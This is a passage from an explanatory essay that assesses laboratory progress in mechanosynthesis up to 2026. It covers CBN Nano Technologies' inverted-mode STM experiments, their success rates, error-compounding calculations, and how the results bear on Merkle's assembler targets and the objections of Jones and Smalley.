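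CBN Nano Technologies comes close to meeting the condition. On paper it had far more than the Collaboration's ideal budget, and its full-time staff worked on Freitas and Merkle's approach. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Clarcia and colleagues, 2026) lists both men among its 47 authors. The company's results are good evidence that money and focus help, since part-time work had produced mainly calculations. They are also evidence that the work is slow. About 17 years passed between the start-up's early days and the first published use of its hydrogen abstraction tool, and that publication came six years after McKechnie's "year or two" estimate, though secrecy may have hidden earlier successes.

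Someone who believes in the conditional forecast can answer that Phoenix's shortest timetable assumed a government project far bigger than this one, and that nobody has tried anything on that scale. It is also unclear when Freitas and Merkle's one to two decades began. If they began when Canadian Bank Note took over in 2017, they would end between 2027 and 2037.

An earlier start would probably have helped less than Merkle suggested, because the tools were worse. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the 2006 simulation would have taken 64 times as long on 1997 computers, or about 6.4 million processor hours. More money in 1997 could have bought more processors, but not the microscopes and chemical methods of 2020.

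Researchers also still disagree about the route. Jeremy Barton, who built the start-up's experimental programme, now runs the Nano Dynamics Institute. According to XPRIZE's *Dr. Jeremy Barton*, he is still working towards a "3D Printer for Atoms", but by using electronics to control molecular machines and drawing on advances in protein engineering.

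## How far had laboratory work come by the end of 2026?

Merkle's 1997 targets for an assembler's size, accuracy and speed make it possible to measure progress without arguing about dates. An assembler of the size he specified would need 300 million operations to copy itself, so to finish in a day it would have to complete each one in about 0.3 milliseconds. He also wanted an error rate better than one in a billion.

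In MIT Technology Review, Merkle compared these targets with what living cells do. A ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, takes tens of milliseconds to add one amino acid and gets perhaps one in 10,000 wrong. An assembler would have to be roughly a hundred times as fast and 100,000 times as accurate. Cells reach about one error in a billion when they copy DNA, but only by checking and correcting their work.

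By the end of 2026, the largest carbon pattern that Merkle's co-authors had published contained 18 atoms. About one in fifteen of their attempts to place a first pair of atoms went wrong.

### Earlier experiments

Microscopists could position single atoms well before Merkle wrote his article. In 1990, IBM researchers published a picture of the company's initials spelled in 35 xenon atoms on nickel. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the microscope's tip only had to drag the atoms into place. The experiment also ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero, which Merkle called "not exactly ideal conditions for large-scale manufacturing".

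Researchers then learned to break strong bonds at chosen places. They used electrons from an STM tip to knock single hydrogen atoms off silicon, and afterwards let in a gas whose molecules reacted only with the bare spots. According to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), this method has produced transistors built around a single atom. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and the method has placed only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic, with atomic precision.

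Merkle proposed using mechanical force to drive the chemistry instead. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan came close to this in 2003, in work that Cowie and colleagues cite. They removed chosen atoms from a silicon surface by pressing on it with the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses forces rather than current. They could also put an atom back into a gap.

Before his own experiments began, Philip Moriarty complained in a debate that nobody had yet pulled a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, and asked how anyone could say there were no obstacles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. His five-year British grant, worth £1.53 million according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*, was meant to fund such a test.

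The best-known result came on silicon. Atoms on the silicon surface in these experiments sit in pairs, with one atom higher than the other. Sweetman, Jarvis and colleagues (2011), in *Toggling bistable atoms via mechanical switching of bond angle*, made a pair tilt the other way by forming a single bond between the microscope tip and one of the pair's atoms. Diamond was much harder to work with. Moriarty explained in a 2011 interview, discussed in Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)*, that researchers had only just managed to image it with atomic resolution.

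The Nottingham group had no experience of this kind of microscopy in 2008, and published seventeen papers on it over the following years. In *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues (2015) listed imaging, control of the tip and the flipping of silicon atoms among their highlights. They also wrote that nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object atom by atom, and asked for funding to attempt it.

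### Turning the microscope upside down

An ordinary STM is a poor chemical tool because its operators seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the metal tip, and their arrangement can change during an experiment. CBN Nano Technologies avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and sample. In its inverted-mode STM, the moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat end, and molecules standing on the sample serve as the sharp tips. Each molecule both images the probe and reacts with it, so the product grows on the probe.

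During its years of secrecy, CBN filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles, as its chemist Damian Allis wrote in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). The company's first academic paper, in August 2025, was about molecules that stand on silicon and hold up a single carbon atom bonded to two hydrogens.

The molecule in the later experiments has a stiff cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three legs bond the cage to the silicon, and on top of the germanium is a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a protective cap. Barrera and colleagues used it to remove hydrogen in these steps:

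1. They heated the probe to 1,200 °C for about five minutes, which left a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, and then covered it with hydrogen.
2. They scanned the probe over the sample. Each upright molecule produced its own image of the probe's flat end, and they chose one molecule and one hydrogen atom.
3. They raised the voltage until the iodine came off, which left the outer carbon atom with a free bond.
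4. They lined the molecule up with the hydrogen, set the voltage to zero, and brought the two surfaces together. If nothing changed, they tried again 50 picometres deeper (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre).
5. When a scan showed a change, they moved to a fresh molecule and used it to inspect the spot.

Bringing the surfaces together makes the reaction happen. At the larger of the two distances the team modelled, the hydrogen would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. This is some 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin, so heat would essentially never push it across. As the surfaces get closer, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, which binds it about 2 electronvolts more strongly than silicon does. The hydrogen moved in 27 of 28 trials.

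### Adding carbon and removing silicon

In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues reported using the same molecule to add carbon. They first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough in the silicon surface. Then they pushed the molecule's two carbon atoms against the bare spot and pulled back. The bond to germanium broke, and the carbon pair, or dimer, stayed on the probe and settled across the trough. Using a fresh molecule each time, the team drew an X out of nine dimers.

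They could also add a dimer to one already in place, forming a new carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest so far. Making two such chains side by side took four successful additions in a row. The single dimers survived for days to weeks under the microscope. Wang, the early investor, put "hundreds of carbon dimers" in his headline, which is fair as a count of all the successes, but no single pattern had more than nine.

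In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the molecule on silicon with no hydrogen on it, where it was much less dependable. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 interactions, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. So the team redesigned it to only remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the top of the molecule more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon every time, even at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms, leaving an L-shaped pit.

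| Team | Operation | Surface and temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrera and colleagues | Remove one hydrogen atom | Silicon with hydrogen, 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Cowie and colleagues | Place a carbon dimer | Silicon with hydrogen, 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Cowie and colleagues | Place a second dimer beside it | Same | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Cowie and colleagues | Extend one dimer to four carbons | Same | 45 of 49 (92%) |
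| Cowie and colleagues | Extend the other dimer | Same | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Blue and colleagues | Place a dimer with the original tool | Bare silicon, 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Blue and colleagues | Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | Bare silicon, 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Blue and colleagues | Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | Bare silicon, 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These figures show what share of the observed changes were the intended ones. Because the teams went deeper until they saw a change, one success could take several approaches. The teams also identified their products mostly by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. For the four-carbon chain, the simulation had a dark line across the middle that the real images lacked, which Cowie and colleagues attributed to limited resolution. They are probably right about what they made, since the changes in the tool and the calculated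 energies agree with it, but the identification is less direct than a chemist could make with a flask of the same substance.

### What the yields mean for anything larger

Success rates multiply. If each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing the eight-carbon pattern without a mistake is

184/197 × 71/73 × 45/49 × 27/32 ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent. At the 93.4 percent of the first step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.934¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Even Merkle's one error in a billion doesn't guarantee a perfect assembler. Over 300 million operations it would give a flawless result about three times in four.

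All 163 attempts to remove silicon succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence). Showing at the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a failure.

Inspection can improve these odds a great deal, because the operators look at each result before they continue. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability f, and the operators can find and undo a share r of the mistakes and then try again. The step ends correctly with probability

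(1 − f) / (1 − fr)

With f at 6.6 percent, undoing nine mistakes in ten raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 0.1 percent to about 49 percent. Undoing 99 in 100 raises it to about 93 percent. But to reach one error in a billion steps, the operators would have to undo all but about one mistake in 70 million.

Blue and colleagues have started to correct mistakes. When one operation left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they noticed it and removed it with another molecule. Other mistakes need different repairs. For example, in 9 of the 24 failures that Cowie and colleagues recorded, the tool took a hydrogen atom from beside the target instead of depositing its carbon, and repairing that means putting a hydrogen atom back.

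Colder equipment would hardly reduce these failures, because mistakes caused by heat should already be extremely rare at 4 kelvin. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the remaining ones may occur because the tool bends sideways, the aim is slightly off, or hydrogen tunnels across, a quantum effect that doesn't need heat. Better tools and better aim could help with all three. A practical factory would probably want warmer equipment, which would add mistakes caused by heat.

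### How the tools compare with Merkle's designs

Once its iodine is removed, CBN's molecule has the same working end that Merkle proposed in 1997 for removing hydrogen. That is a success for a design that was almost thirty years old, although Merkle intended it for diamond and CBN used silicon. CBN used silicon partly because an STM needs a surface that conducts electricity, and pure diamond is an insulator.

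Merkle's tool for placing carbon held the dimer at both ends, while CBN's molecule holds it at only one. As a result, CBN's molecule does the work of two of Merkle's tools, removing hydrogen where it meets hydrogen and leaving carbon where it meets a bare spot. This saves designing a second tool, but it also means that an attempt to place carbon can remove a hydrogen atom instead.

The hydrogen deposition tool has a precedent from another laboratory. In 2017 Taleana Huff, who now works at CBN, and her colleagues at the University of Alberta used a microscope tip to bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon mechanically. CBN's three papers include no comparable demonstration of the tin-based molecule that Merkle had suggested for depositing hydrogen, or of his carbene tool.

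Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon-germanium bond was 0.06 electronvolts stronger than the new carbon-silicon bond, which suggests that the carbon should usually go back with the tool. In the experiment, it usually stayed on the surface. A difference that small is within the method's error, so this calculation couldn't predict where the carbon would end up. Their fuller simulation of the whole movement did produce the right structure.

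### The objections of Jones and Smalley

The chemist David Jones, a columnist for *Nature*, argued in the 1990s that an assembler would fail because single atoms are "amazingly mobile and reactive" and would combine with air, water, one another or the assembler itself. Merkle replied that the machine would work in a vacuum or an inert gas. He added that a reactive tool doesn't endanger its surroundings if something holds it in place, just as a hot soldering iron doesn't burn the person using it.

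On this point the experiments support Merkle. CBN's molecules kept their free bonds in a vacuum for long enough to be useful, and reacted mostly where the operators aimed them. The nine hydrogen atoms removed by accident show that these tools sometimes react in the wrong place. Keeping billions of them clean inside a working machine would be a much harder test.

In 2001 Smalley expanded his earlier remark about fat and sticky fingers into an argument that assemblers were impossible. He wrote that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms and that there is no room for enough fingers to control them all. Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others answered that many reactions need only two reactants, one fixed to a surface and the other held by a single tool, and that ribosomes already build molecules by positioning their parts. In 2003 Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together along a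 few directions would mostly give the wrong product. He thought the tool would have to be something like an enzyme, which would need water.

CBN's operators lined up two reacting parts, moved them straight together and apart in a vacuum, and usually got the product they wanted. Smalley had said almost exactly this would fail, so his claim is wrong as a general rule. But the original tool on bare silicon behaved much as he had predicted, giving a different product nearly half the time, until the chemists redesigned it. *Mechanosynthesis*, an assessment in the cryonics publication Biostasis, concludes that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these limited systems. That seems right, although cryonicists have an interest in that conclusion.

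Allis goes too far in his biography on Somewhereville when he credits the 2026 results with resolving the whole feasibility debate. Smalley also believed that very few reactions and products would suit the method, and a handful of reactions on one material can't show whether he was right. Support for the basic principle also didn't come only from CBN. Moriarty and colleagues, critics of Drexler's wider vision, had already called chemistry driven by mechanical force "a demonstrably valid process" in 2015.

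### What is still missing

CBN uses each molecule once and then moves to another. Freitas and Merkle's simulated toolset includes reactions for recharging spent tools, but the three papers contain no experiments with such reactions. A factory could not work for long without recharging its tools or receiving a steady supply of new ones.

The products are also very simple, and mechanosynthesis has not yet made anything as complex as the tools it uses. The four-carbon chain is attached to the silicon at both ends, whereas in diamond each carbon atom bonds to four neighbours in a rigid three-dimensional network. The cage in CBN's tool has the shape of the smallest unit of that network, which has ten atoms, and chemists make it in a flask.

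The best comparison for speed is an automated system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which does an easier job. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained to recognise carbon monoxide molecules on copper and slide them into position with an STM tip. The software learned which voltage, current and speed worked best. It arranged 37 molecules in about 900 moves over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), and a person still had to step in when the tip went bad. Each move took about a minute. At that rate, 300 million operations would take 570 years, and finishing them in a day would take more than 200,000 probes at once. CBN's published work used one probe at a time, and nobody has come close to building a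 machine that copies itself.

No outside laboratory appears to have repeated CBN's experiments. Everyone who signed the June paper works or has worked for the company, which has applied for patents and treats the underlying data as its property, though academics may ask to see some of it. Earlier work in Osaka, Nottingham and Alberta makes the results easier to believe, but none of those groups used CBN's tools. CBN doesn't seem to have published another experiment between June and December 2026. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the next step is carbon pairs with one or two hydrogen atoms attached. If only one end has hydrogen, the operators would have to control which way round the pair goes.

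Other researchers have made much larger structures by giving up control over each step. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long one into a chosen shape, and a single piece can contain several hundred thousand atoms. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous digest, lists new design rules for folding such pieces faster and with fewer failures. DNA origami resembles building with large molecular blocks, which Merkle had suggested as an intermediate stage, and it produces billions of copies at once. But the strands assemble on their own in water, and the resulting structure is far too soft to hold a tool as steadily as diamond would.
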